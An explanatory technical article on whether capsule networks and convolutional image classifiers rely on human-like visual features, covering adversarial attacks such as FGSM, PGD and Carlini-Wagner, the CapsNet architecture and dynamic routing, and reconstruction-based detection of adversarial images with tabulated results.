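# Do capsule and convolutional networks use the visual features people use?

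## What it means for a network to use the features people use

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels that people gave to a large set of images. It rewards right answers, whichever patterns in the image produce them. A network can therefore agree with people on nearly every ordinary image while relying on patterns that people do not notice.

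A network and a person can disagree about an image after someone alters it slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network (one that passes small filters across the whole image), changed its answer to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. A person still sees the same panda in the altered photograph, so some property of the image affects the network's answer but not the person's.

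### Adversarial examples and the bound on them

Write x for a clean image, y for its correct class and f(x) for the class that the network assigns. An adversarial example is an image

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ f(x) = y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the change the attacker adds to the image, and ε is the perturbation bound. The usual measure of δ is the max norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a bound of ε = 0.1 allows the attacker to shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the range. Some attacks instead use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

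The bound is a proxy for the condition that people still see the original class, which no program can check directly. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a bound of 0.25 on handwritten digits by pointing out that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. But other perturbations of similar size can change which digit people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built an image editor that enforced the bound, and one of them used it to turn digits into other digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label the results. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 88% of the hand-made images with a bound of ε = 0.4, and for 26% with ε = 0.3. They also proved that a distance measure that always tracked people's classes would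 be as hard to construct as a classifier that always agreed with people. The choice of ε is therefore a convention, and human labellers still have to judge whether an attacked image looks like its original class.

Attacks differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class t, so that f(x') = t, which is harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, as the capsule studies define it, the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. The attacker trains a substitute network with the same architecture, attacks the substitute, and then tries the resulting images on the target. This often works because different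 networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, the number that training reduces, and θ is the network's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction and moves every pixel by the full ε. A targeted attack computes the loss for the class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

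Goodfellow and colleagues traced the large effect of such small steps to the way networks add up their inputs. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.01 the sum grows by about 31m, as much as if about 31 values with weight m had gone from 0 to 1, their full range. To a person, the change looks like a faint haze. With ε = 0.25, FGSM caused one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

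FGSM is quick but fairly crude. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller FGSM steps and clips the total change to the bound after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in nearly the same way, usually from a random starting point within the bound, and researchers commonly treat it as the standard strong attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner described FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change. Their own attack (CW) searches for the smallest change by minimising the ℓ2 size of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the network misclassifies the input.

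### What counts as a feature

A feature here is a property of the image that changes the network's output. It may be something with a name, such as a closed loop or a furry texture, or a faint, unnamed pattern spread over hundreds of pixels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines useful and robustly useful features for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the class on average, E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ to each image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the class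 by making changes too small for people to see.

They then showed that networks can learn from non-robust features alone. They started from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class t, and relabelled the image as t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats labelled "dog", for example. A new network trained on these images and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled ones scored 63.3% when t was chosen at random and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed t, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. The 43.7% is stronger evidence because, with a fixed t, everything a person can see in a training image points to the wrong class. A network that learned the visible content would score below chance on the test, so this network must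 have learned from the perturbations.

Not every adversarial example depends on such features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as a separate class of "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like features are as useful as natural ones, since if they were, it should be possible to learn good general representations from them alone. A successful attack therefore proves that the network responds differently from people, but it does not by itself prove that the network relies on a hidden, generally valid pattern.

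### Three readings of "human-aligned"

A claim that a network's features are aligned with human perception can mean shared errors, shared sensitivity or shared invariance. Each meaning requires a different test.

Shared errors means that the network errs where people would err. Counting errors is not enough, since two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap image by image and corrected it for chance:

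κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. These results apply to the networks of that time. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that a high κ is necessary for two observers to share a strategy but does not prove that they do.

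Shared sensitivity means that changes that alter the network's answer also alter people's answer. Every true adversarial example is a counterexample. Researchers can test for shared sensitivity by showing attacked images to people, or by checking whether changing an image along the network's gradient keeps it close to the data manifold, the small subset of all possible images that natural images lie near.

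Shared invariance is the converse requirement, that images the network treats as equivalent should look equivalent to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested this with a network that could be run backwards. Its last layer retained all the information in the image, but only 1,000 of the layer's numbers, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection, determined the network's output. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network's output for it was identical to its output for the first. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted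 it until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a natural image. When people sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, they did little better than guess on those matched at the late stages of ten standard vision networks.

A network can have shared sensitivity without shared invariance, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a network that classifies every image as a "3" has no adversarial examples, because no change to an image changes its output. It has perfect shared sensitivity but no shared invariance.

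Real networks can fail in the same way, but less severely. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network by Zhang and others that was mathematically guaranteed to classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any perturbation within ε = 0.4. This is an excellent result by the usual standard of adversarial robustness, but some perturbations within that bound change people's answers. On 100 images from an automated procedure that tried to turn one digit into another, the network kept the original label for 96% and agreed with the human labellers on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12%, about what guessing would give. The proof was correct, but part of what it guaranteed was that the network would keep its answer even when the image had become a different digit.

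The same study suggests that training for robustness can make this worse. On images that people judged to have changed class within ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and one trained against PGD at that bound never did. The sample was small, since the automated procedure changed people's reading of only 21 images in 100 at that bound, but networks trained against larger perturbations did steadily worse. The trade-off may not be inevitable, since *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of failure in a convolutional network trained on both kinds of image at once. It also found that the earlier automated procedure often mislabelled its images, and went back to human labels.

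Feather and colleagues also found that a network's sensitivity score was not enough to predict its invariance score. They compared two variants of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One had extra filtering to prevent distortion when the network shrinks the image, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. Both resisted adversarial perturbations about equally well, but people recognised the matched images from the filtered network much more often.

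### The capsule claim and the images behind it

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared convolutional networks with capsule networks, whose units work in groups that encode whether something is present and its properties. They concluded that capsule networks use "features that are more aligned with human perception". The following sections examine that claim.

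The experiments use four datasets of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, centred on a plain background. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, shoes and bags. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, often with neighbouring digits in view. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and is the only one of the four with varied natural scenes.

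| Dataset | Main ε (max norm) | Error on clean images, capsule network | Error on clean images, convolutional controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.6–0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.6% | 9.3–9.5% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 10.7% | 9.3–9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 7.8% | not reported |

Qin and colleagues chose the training settings so that the networks would perform about equally on clean images, and their accuracy is nearly equal on the first three datasets. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the architectures. Comparing their ordinary errors on MNIST doesn't help either, because each network misclassifies fewer than one image in a hundred, which leaves too few errors to compare.

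The argument instead rests on two results from attacks on the capsule network. First, Qin and colleagues found that the success of their attacks depended heavily on how similar the original class and the target class look, which is a form of shared errors. For example, the network might mistake a shirt for a T-shirt far more easily than a bag for a pullover. Second, many of the images that changed the network's answer had come to resemble the target class, as shared sensitivity requires. They judged the resemblance by eye in both cases. The hand-edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues show that an image can change class in this way within the bound of 0.3 that Qin and colleagues used on MNIST. Qin and colleagues' argument does not involve shared invariance, the property that the certified digit network lacked.

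## How capsule and convolutional networks represent an object

Capsule networks and convolutional networks both start by passing small filters over the image. They differ in how they combine the local responses to classify the image. Each unit in a convolutional network outputs a single number that measures how strongly one pattern is present. A capsule outputs a vector, which also describes the pattern's properties, and the network gives more weight to vectors that agree with each other. If capsule networks use more human-like features, as Qin and colleagues concluded, the cause should be these differences or how they affect what the network learns.

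### Convolution, pooling and what pooling discards

A unit in a convolutional layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by a grid of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. It then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is a single number, or scalar. The layer applies the same filter at every position, so a filter for vertical edges produces a map of where vertical edges occur. A layer typically has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own map.

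If an object moves three pixels to the right, its responses on a convolutional layer's feature maps move to the right as well. This property is called equivariance and is written f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), where T is the shift and f is the layer. Convolution has this property for shifts but not for other changes, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning with Capsules*, a survey of the field. For example, rotating the image does not simply rotate the map.

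Many convolutional networks then shrink the maps by pooling. Max-pooling divides a map into small blocks, often 2 × 2, and keeps only the largest response in each block. Its output stays the same when the strongest response moves within its block, which is a local form of invariance, f(T(x)) = f(x). Pooling makes the network's answer less sensitive to small shifts and leaves later layers less to compute, but those layers lose the exact position of the response. After two rounds of 2 × 2 pooling, a map gives a response's position only to within a 4 × 4 block.

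Capsule researchers argue that the arrangement of parts often decides what an object is. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the "Picasso problem". A picture of a face with the eyes, nose and mouth shuffled still contains all the right parts, so a network that mainly checks for parts may still classify it as a face. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) also argue, in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, that convolutional networks handle rotation, scale and slant inefficiently. Convolution deals with shifts automatically, but for these other changes a network needs either more copies of its detectors or more training images. Covering every combination of ten rotations, ten scales and ten slants would take 1,000 copies of each detector.

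The objection to pooling is weaker for classification than for tasks that require an object's location, because moving a shoe does not change its class. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) found in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* that a small convolutional network that averages each feature map over the whole image classified slanted and rescaled digits more accurately than the capsule network did. Sabour and colleagues' original MNIST comparison does not test the objection, because their convolutional baseline had no pooling layers.

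### Capsules and the layers of CapsNet

Sabour and colleagues define a capsule as a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector that represents one kind of object or object part. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the object or part is present. Its direction represents properties such as position, size, slant or texture, and its entries are the pose parameters. For example, if a capsule for a pen stroke outputs a vector with two entries, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both mean that a stroke is present with probability 0.9, but the strokes have different properties. Because a capsule outputs only one vector, it can represent only one instance of its kind at each location.

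Capsules output vectors so that they can represent the geometry of an object's parts. When the viewpoint changes, pixel values change in complicated ways, but the position of a nose relative to its face stays the same. If a capsule's output held the position and angle of the nose, one fixed matrix could convert them into the position and angle of the face from any viewpoint, so the network would have to learn the relation only once. But De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in training forces the vector's entries to be geometric quantities. They also name alignment with human perception as a goal of the design, not as a measured result.

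CapsNet, the 2017 network, has three layers and a separate network that reconstructs the image. The layers below are for MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes and add up to the 8.2 million that Sabour and colleagues give.

| Part | Operation | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 256 filters of 9 × 9, then ReLU | 256 maps of 20 × 20 | 0.02 million |
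| Primary capsules | 256 filters of 9 × 9 in steps of two pixels, in groups of eight | 1,152 vectors with 8 entries | 5.3 million |
| Digit capsules | transformation matrices and routing | 10 vectors with 16 entries | 1.5 million |
| Reconstruction network | fully connected layers of 512, 1,024 and 784 units | an image of 28 × 28 | 1.4 million |

The primary capsules, the lowest level of capsules, come from an ordinary convolution with 256 maps, which the network sorts into 32 groups of eight. At each of 6 × 6 positions, the eight numbers in a group form one vector, which gives 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 capsules. At this level the network still encodes position mostly by which capsule is active, as a convolutional network does. The ten digit capsules have no position of their own, so any information they keep about position must be in the entries of their vectors.

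About two thirds of CapsNet's parameters belong to a standard convolution. CapsNet detects its first patterns in the same way as a convolutional network. If those patterns are more human-like than a convolutional network's, the difference must come from the upper layers, whose errors determine which filters the lower layers learn during training.

### Transformation matrices, votes and the squashing function

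Let uᵢ be the output of primary capsule i. For every class j, the network multiplies this vector by a learned transformation matrix Wᵢⱼ:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ.

The result ûᵢⱼ is capsule i's vote for class j. This 16-entry vector is a prediction of digit capsule j's output if the part capsule i detected belongs to a digit of class j. Each pair of a primary capsule and a class has its own matrix, for 11,520 matrices in all.

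Digit capsule j adds up the votes, each with a weight cᵢⱼ that routing determines:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ.

The sum sⱼ can have any length, so the network applies a squashing function, which keeps the direction and brings the length below 1:

vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖).

A vector sum of length L gives an output of length L² / (1 + L²). This shrinks short vectors almost to zero and brings the length of long ones close to 1. For example, lengths of 1/3, 1 and 3 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The primary capsules use the same function.

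### Dynamic routing

Routing sets the weights cᵢⱼ separately for each image. The network starts with a score bᵢⱼ = 0 for every pair of primary capsule and class, and then repeats four steps:

1. It converts the scores of each primary capsule into weights that add up to 1 over the classes: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).
2. It computes the weighted sum of votes sⱼ for each class.
3. It squashes each sum to get the output vⱼ.
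4. It adds the agreement between vote and output to the score: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ.

The agreement vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ is the scalar product of the output and the vote. It is large when both are long and point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions. When a primary capsule's vote for a class agrees with the output for that class, the capsule's weight towards that class increases in the next round, and its weights towards the other classes decrease because all its weights add up to 1.

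For example, a network might have two primary capsules, two classes and votes with two entries each. The capsules' votes are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) for class A, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for class B. All weights start at 0.5.

The weighted sum for A is 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0.9, 0.1) = (0.95, 0.05). Its squared length is 0.905, so the output has length 0.905 / 1.905 ≈ 0.475 and is about (0.474, 0.025). The two votes for B cancel, so B's output is zero. The first capsule's agreement is then (1, 0) · (0.474, 0.025) ≈ 0.474 with A and 0 with B, and its new weight towards A is

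exp(0.474) / (exp(0.474) + exp(0)) ≈ 1.607 / 2.607 ≈ 0.62.

Two more passes give these values:

| Pass | First capsule's weight towards A | Second capsule's weight towards A | Length of A's output | Length of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.575 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.0004 |

If the network added up only the lengths of the votes, B would win narrowly, by 2 to about 1.91. A wins because its votes point the same way. B's votes cancel in the first pass, when all the weights are still equal, so adding the vectors is enough to favour agreement. Routing only strengthens this preference.

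A network with a single routing iteration never uses the updated scores, so all the weights stay equal, at 0.1 for ten classes, and the digit layer reduces to a fixed linear map followed by squashing. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the transformation matrices to a fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs. Sabour and colleagues recommend three iterations. They observed that the scores barely change by the fifth and that more iterations tend to make the network overfit to peculiarities of the training images. Routing also runs when the trained network classifies new images, as *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes, so an attacker who changes pixels changes the routing weights too.

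Since each capsule's weights add up to 1, a capsule that responds to the background must still send its output to some class. This is a problem in a photograph of a frog in grass, though not in an image of a digit on a plain background. For CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues added a "none-of-the-above" option to the routing, and they attributed the network's weaker performance on that dataset to its varied backgrounds.

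### The margin loss

The class with the longest output vector is the network's answer. To train the network, Sabour and colleagues apply a margin loss to each class k:

Lₖ = Tₖ · max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − Tₖ) · max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)².

Tₖ is 1 if an object of class k is in the image and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises a correct class whose vector is shorter than 0.9, and the second penalises a wrong class whose vector is longer than 0.1. The factor 0.5 keeps the many absent classes from shrinking all the vectors early in training. If A is the correct class in the example above, its length of 0.66 after three passes adds (0.9 − 0.66)² ≈ 0.058 to the loss, and B adds nothing.

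A convolutional classifier normally computes one number per class, the logit, and uses a softmax function to convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. More evidence for one class therefore lowers the probability of the others. CapsNet's vector lengths need not add up to 1, so two classes can both score high. Sabour and colleagues chose CapsNet's loss so that the network could recognise two overlapping digits in one image.

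### The masked reconstruction network

The last part of CapsNet rebuilds the image from the digit capsules. During training, a mask sets every digit capsule except the one for the correct class to zero. The remaining vector passes through two hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 units and an output layer with one unit per pixel. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared differences between the output and the original pixels, multiplied by 0.0005. Each image has 784 pixels, so a reconstruction that was wrong by the full brightness range at every pixel would add only 0.39 to the total loss, compared with the 0.81 that the margin loss adds when the correct class's vector has length zero.

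The reconstruction network receives 160 numbers, 144 of which the mask sets to zero. The position of the other 16 identifies the class, and their values specify which member of the class to draw. Drawing it accurately requires a good deal of information about the image, so training makes the capsules encode that information in those 16 values, as *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) explains. When the correct class is unknown, the mask keeps the capsule of the predicted class instead. This class-conditional reconstruction was later used to detect adversarial images.

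Sabour and colleagues tested what the entries represent by changing one at a time, in steps of 0.05 between −0.25 and 0.25, and redrawing the digit. One of the 16 entries almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled the thickness of the stroke, the slant, the size of the loop in a 6 or the length of the tail of a 2. Some combined several of these changes.

The class score depends only on the length of a digit capsule's vector, while the properties people can name, such as stroke thickness, are in its direction. A capsule can therefore represent a thick 3 and a thin 3 differently and give both the same score. The top layer keeps information that people can interpret, but this does not show that the network's decision depends on it.

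### Matrix capsules

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) revised the design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* to address three faults they saw in it. Using a vector's length as a probability requires the squashing function, which they call unprincipled. The cosine used to measure agreement barely differs between good and very good agreement. Vectors also need large transformation matrices, with 256 parameters for vectors of 16 entries. In the new version, each capsule has a 4 × 4 pose matrix, which needs a transformation matrix of only 16 parameters, and a separate number for the probability that its object is present. Routing uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard clustering method. It alternates between computing the mean and spread of the votes assigned to each higher capsule and reassigning the votes to the capsules that fit them best. A higher capsule becomes active when it receives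 a tight cluster of votes. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, this network had an error of 1.8% with 310,000 parameters, compared with 5.2% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million.

*Limitation of capsule networks* (2019) proves that a network with EM routing cannot distinguish an input from its negation. If every pose matrix changes sign, every vote does too, and each cluster moves to the opposite point with the same spread, so the activations do not change. The 2017 formulas have the same symmetry, because flipping the sign of both vote and output leaves their product unchanged. The negation applies to the values that enter the capsule layers, so it is not the same as a photographic negative. This invariance comes from the mathematics of agreement-based routing, not from anything known about human vision.

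### The convolutional controls

Qin and colleagues used the 2017 capsule design, not matrix capsules, and compared it with two convolutional networks that also reconstruct their input. The first, CNN+CR, imitates the capsule layout by dividing the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, into one group of units per class. The values in each group add up to the logit for its class and also serve as the pose parameters. If the group for "3" had the values 2, 0 and 1.5, its logit would be 3.5. If "3" were the predicted class, the reconstruction network would receive those three values, and a mask would set all the other groups to zero. The second network, CNN+R, reconstructs the image from the whole penultimate layer without a mask. According to Qin and colleagues, the mask is the only difference between the two networks, so comparing them tests the effect of making the reconstruction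 depend on the predicted class.

All three networks have the same number of parameters on each dataset, and they share the same reconstruction network design, optimiser and number of passes through the training data. Their errors on clean images are close, though CapsNet's is slightly higher on SVHN. Of the two controls, CNN+CR has the higher error on MNIST (0.7% against 0.6%) and the lower one on SVHN (9.3% against 9.5%). Frosst and colleagues, who introduced the controls in 2018, report the same figures for the two convolutional networks on every dataset but with the networks reversed, so one of the two papers probably swapped the columns. The controls never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the swap does not affect the comparison with CapsNet.

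None of these networks is especially accurate. In 2017, Sabour and colleagues reached errors of 0.25% on MNIST and 4.3% on SVHN with CapsNet. Qin and colleagues aimed for equal performance and did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so their results come from moderately good classifiers, not the best that either architecture could achieve. The networks also differ in computation despite their matched parameter counts, because routing repeats its steps for every image without adding parameters.

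CNN+CR is the closer control, because it shares the masked reconstruction with CapsNet. Several differences remain:

| | CapsNet | CNN+CR |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each class group | votes, through a separate matrix for each primary capsule and class | ordinary weighted sums of the layer below |
| Weights when classifying a new image | partly set by routing for that image | fixed after training |
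| Limit on the group's values | squashing keeps the vector's length below 1 | no squashing |
| Class score | length of the vector | sum of the values |
| Classification loss | margin loss on each length | a loss on the logits, normally softmax with cross-entropy |

Some of these differences can affect an attack without making the features more human-like. For example, the slope of the squashing function's output length is 2L / (1 + L²)², where L is the input length. This is about 0.06 for a confident class with L = 3 and about 0.02 for an absent class with L = 0.01, so the gradients that an attacker follows can be small where the network is most certain. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so small values alone do not stop them, but values that a computer rounds to zero would. Hinton and colleagues checked for this in their matrix capsules and found fewer zeros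 in the gradient than in that of their convolutional network, although the values were about a hundred times smaller.

A gap between CapsNet and CNN+CR under attack could thus come from the votes, the routing, the squashing, the class scoring method or the loss. The controls in Qin and colleagues' study isolate the effect of the mask but do not separate these five factors from each other.

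## Detecting adversarial images by reconstructing them

In 2018, Frosst and colleagues used CapsNet's reconstruction network to detect adversarial images. Their method, DARCCC (Detecting Adversaries by Reconstruction from Class Conditional Capsules), flags an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Qin and colleagues then tried the method on more kinds of attack and on images with ordinary damage such as blur. CapsNet did better than the convolutional controls on most of these tests. The claim about human-like features came from Qin and colleagues' attempt to explain this result.

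### How the detector works

Let v be the pose parameters of the class that the network predicts for an image x, and r(v) the class-conditional reconstruction from them. The detector computes the Euclidean distance between this reconstruction and the original,

d(x) = ‖r(v) − x‖₂,

and flags x if d(x) is larger than a threshold θ. The two convolutional controls use the same test on their own reconstructions.

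Frosst and colleagues set the threshold θ at the 95th percentile of d(x) for clean validation images held out from training, so the detector gives a false alarm on 5% of those images. Setting θ requires no adversarial examples, so the method isn't tied to a particular attack. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The best choice depends on how often attacks occur, and neither study tuned the threshold.

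The reconstruction network learns to turn the vector of the "3" capsule into a picture of a 3. Suppose an attacker alters a 5 so that CapsNet classifies it as a "3", although people still see a 5. The reconstruction network then receives the "3" capsule's vector and should produce something like a 3, whose strokes do not match those of the 5. Frosst and colleagues show this with a 6 and a 9 that they altered until the network classified them as "1". The reconstructions look more like a 1 than the altered images do. For clean digits, too, reconstructions from the correct capsule are typically much closer to the image than reconstructions from the other nine.

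The distance is therefore evidence about which features the network uses. An image classified as a "3" should reconstruct well if it looks like a 3, and badly if the network classified it that way for unrelated reasons. A detector that only estimated whether an image looks natural would not check whether it looks like its assigned class. Such a detector could also miss attacks if adversarial examples can occur among natural-looking images, as Qin and colleagues note some researchers argue.

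### The undetected rate

Researchers often measure a detector by its true positive rate, the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Qin and colleagues object that an attack that fails to change the network's answer does no harm, so a detector does not need to catch it. They instead report the success rate S and the undetected rate R. For N untargeted attacks, these are

S = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

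R = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and d(x'ᵢ) ≤ θ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For targeted attacks, the condition f(x'ᵢ) = tᵢ replaces f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Qin and colleagues drew each target class tᵢ at random from the nine wrong ones.

The undetected rate, R, can be low because the classifier is hard to fool or because the detector catches most of the attacks that succeed. Dividing R by the success rate, S, helps distinguish these cases because it gives the share of successful attacks that get past the detector. If 55 of 100 attacks succeed and 10 of those get past the detector, the undetected rate is 10%, but R/S is 18%.

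### Results on standard attacks

Qin and colleagues used four white-box attacks. FGSM, BIM and PGD stayed within the bounds given earlier, while the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed bound. They ran PGD for 200 to 1,000 steps, depending on the dataset, so that it would converge. The table gives the success rate and then the undetected rate, both in per cent, for PGD and CW.

| Dataset and attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
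|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted PGD | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST, untargeted PGD | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST, targeted CW | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
| MNIST, untargeted CW | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted PGD | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted PGD | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted CW | 100 / 26 | 87 / 37 | 99 / 81 |
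| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted CW | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN, targeted PGD | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
| SVHN, untargeted PGD | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| SVHN, targeted CW | 100 / 90 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
| SVHN, untargeted CW | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

All three networks have an undetected rate of 0% for PGD on MNIST, including CNN+R, whose reconstruction has no class mask. A mismatch between the image and the predicted class is therefore not needed to explain these detections. The noise that the attack adds may be enough. If PGD shifted all 784 pixels by the full 0.3, the attacked digit would be √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 away from the original. A digit made of 100 fully inked pixels is 10 away from a blank image. Real perturbations are somewhat smaller because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, but even a perfect reconstruction of the original digit could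 be far from the attacked one.

A finding by Frosst and colleagues fits this explanation. They made attacks on a separate convolutional network and transferred them to all three types of network. The detector flagged perturbed images whether or not the perturbation had changed the network's answer, so a flagged image is not necessarily one that the network classified for the wrong reasons.

CW is more informative because it searches for the smallest change to the image in Euclidean distance, so the change itself adds little to the distance between the image and its reconstruction. On MNIST, the undetected rate for targeted CW is 2% for CapsNet, 8% for CNN+CR and 47% for CNN+R. The two convolutional networks differ only in the mask, yet the gap between them is 39 points, compared with 45 between CapsNet and CNN+R. On this dataset, making the reconstruction depend on the predicted class therefore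 matters more than using capsules. In the targeted PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, however, CNN+CR has a higher undetected rate than CNN+R, so the mask does not help there.

Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that capsule networks "always perform better than convolutional networks" across the attacks, but in the body of the paper they write "almost always", which is more accurate. Their full results for the standard attacks cover 24 combinations of dataset, attack and aim (targeted or untargeted). CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate in 15 of them and ties at 0% with both controls in six, all on MNIST. At least one control does better in the remaining three, which are untargeted BIM and PGD on Fashion-MNIST and untargeted CW on SVHN.

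The exceptions on Fashion-MNIST are substantial. For untargeted PGD, the undetected rate is 51% for CapsNet, 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R. CapsNet's classifier was the hardest of the three to fool, but about 59% of the successful attacks on it passed the detector, possibly because an untargeted attack can end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. If CapsNet classifies an altered shirt as a T-shirt, the reconstruction of a T-shirt may match the shirt quite well. A random target class is usually less similar to the original image's class. The rates combine all pairs of classes, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

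If that is the reason, a high undetected rate would be a sign of human-like errors. Qin and colleagues instead treat a low undetected rate as a success that human-like features would explain. The rate alone cannot show which interpretation is right, so someone has to look at the images that go undetected.

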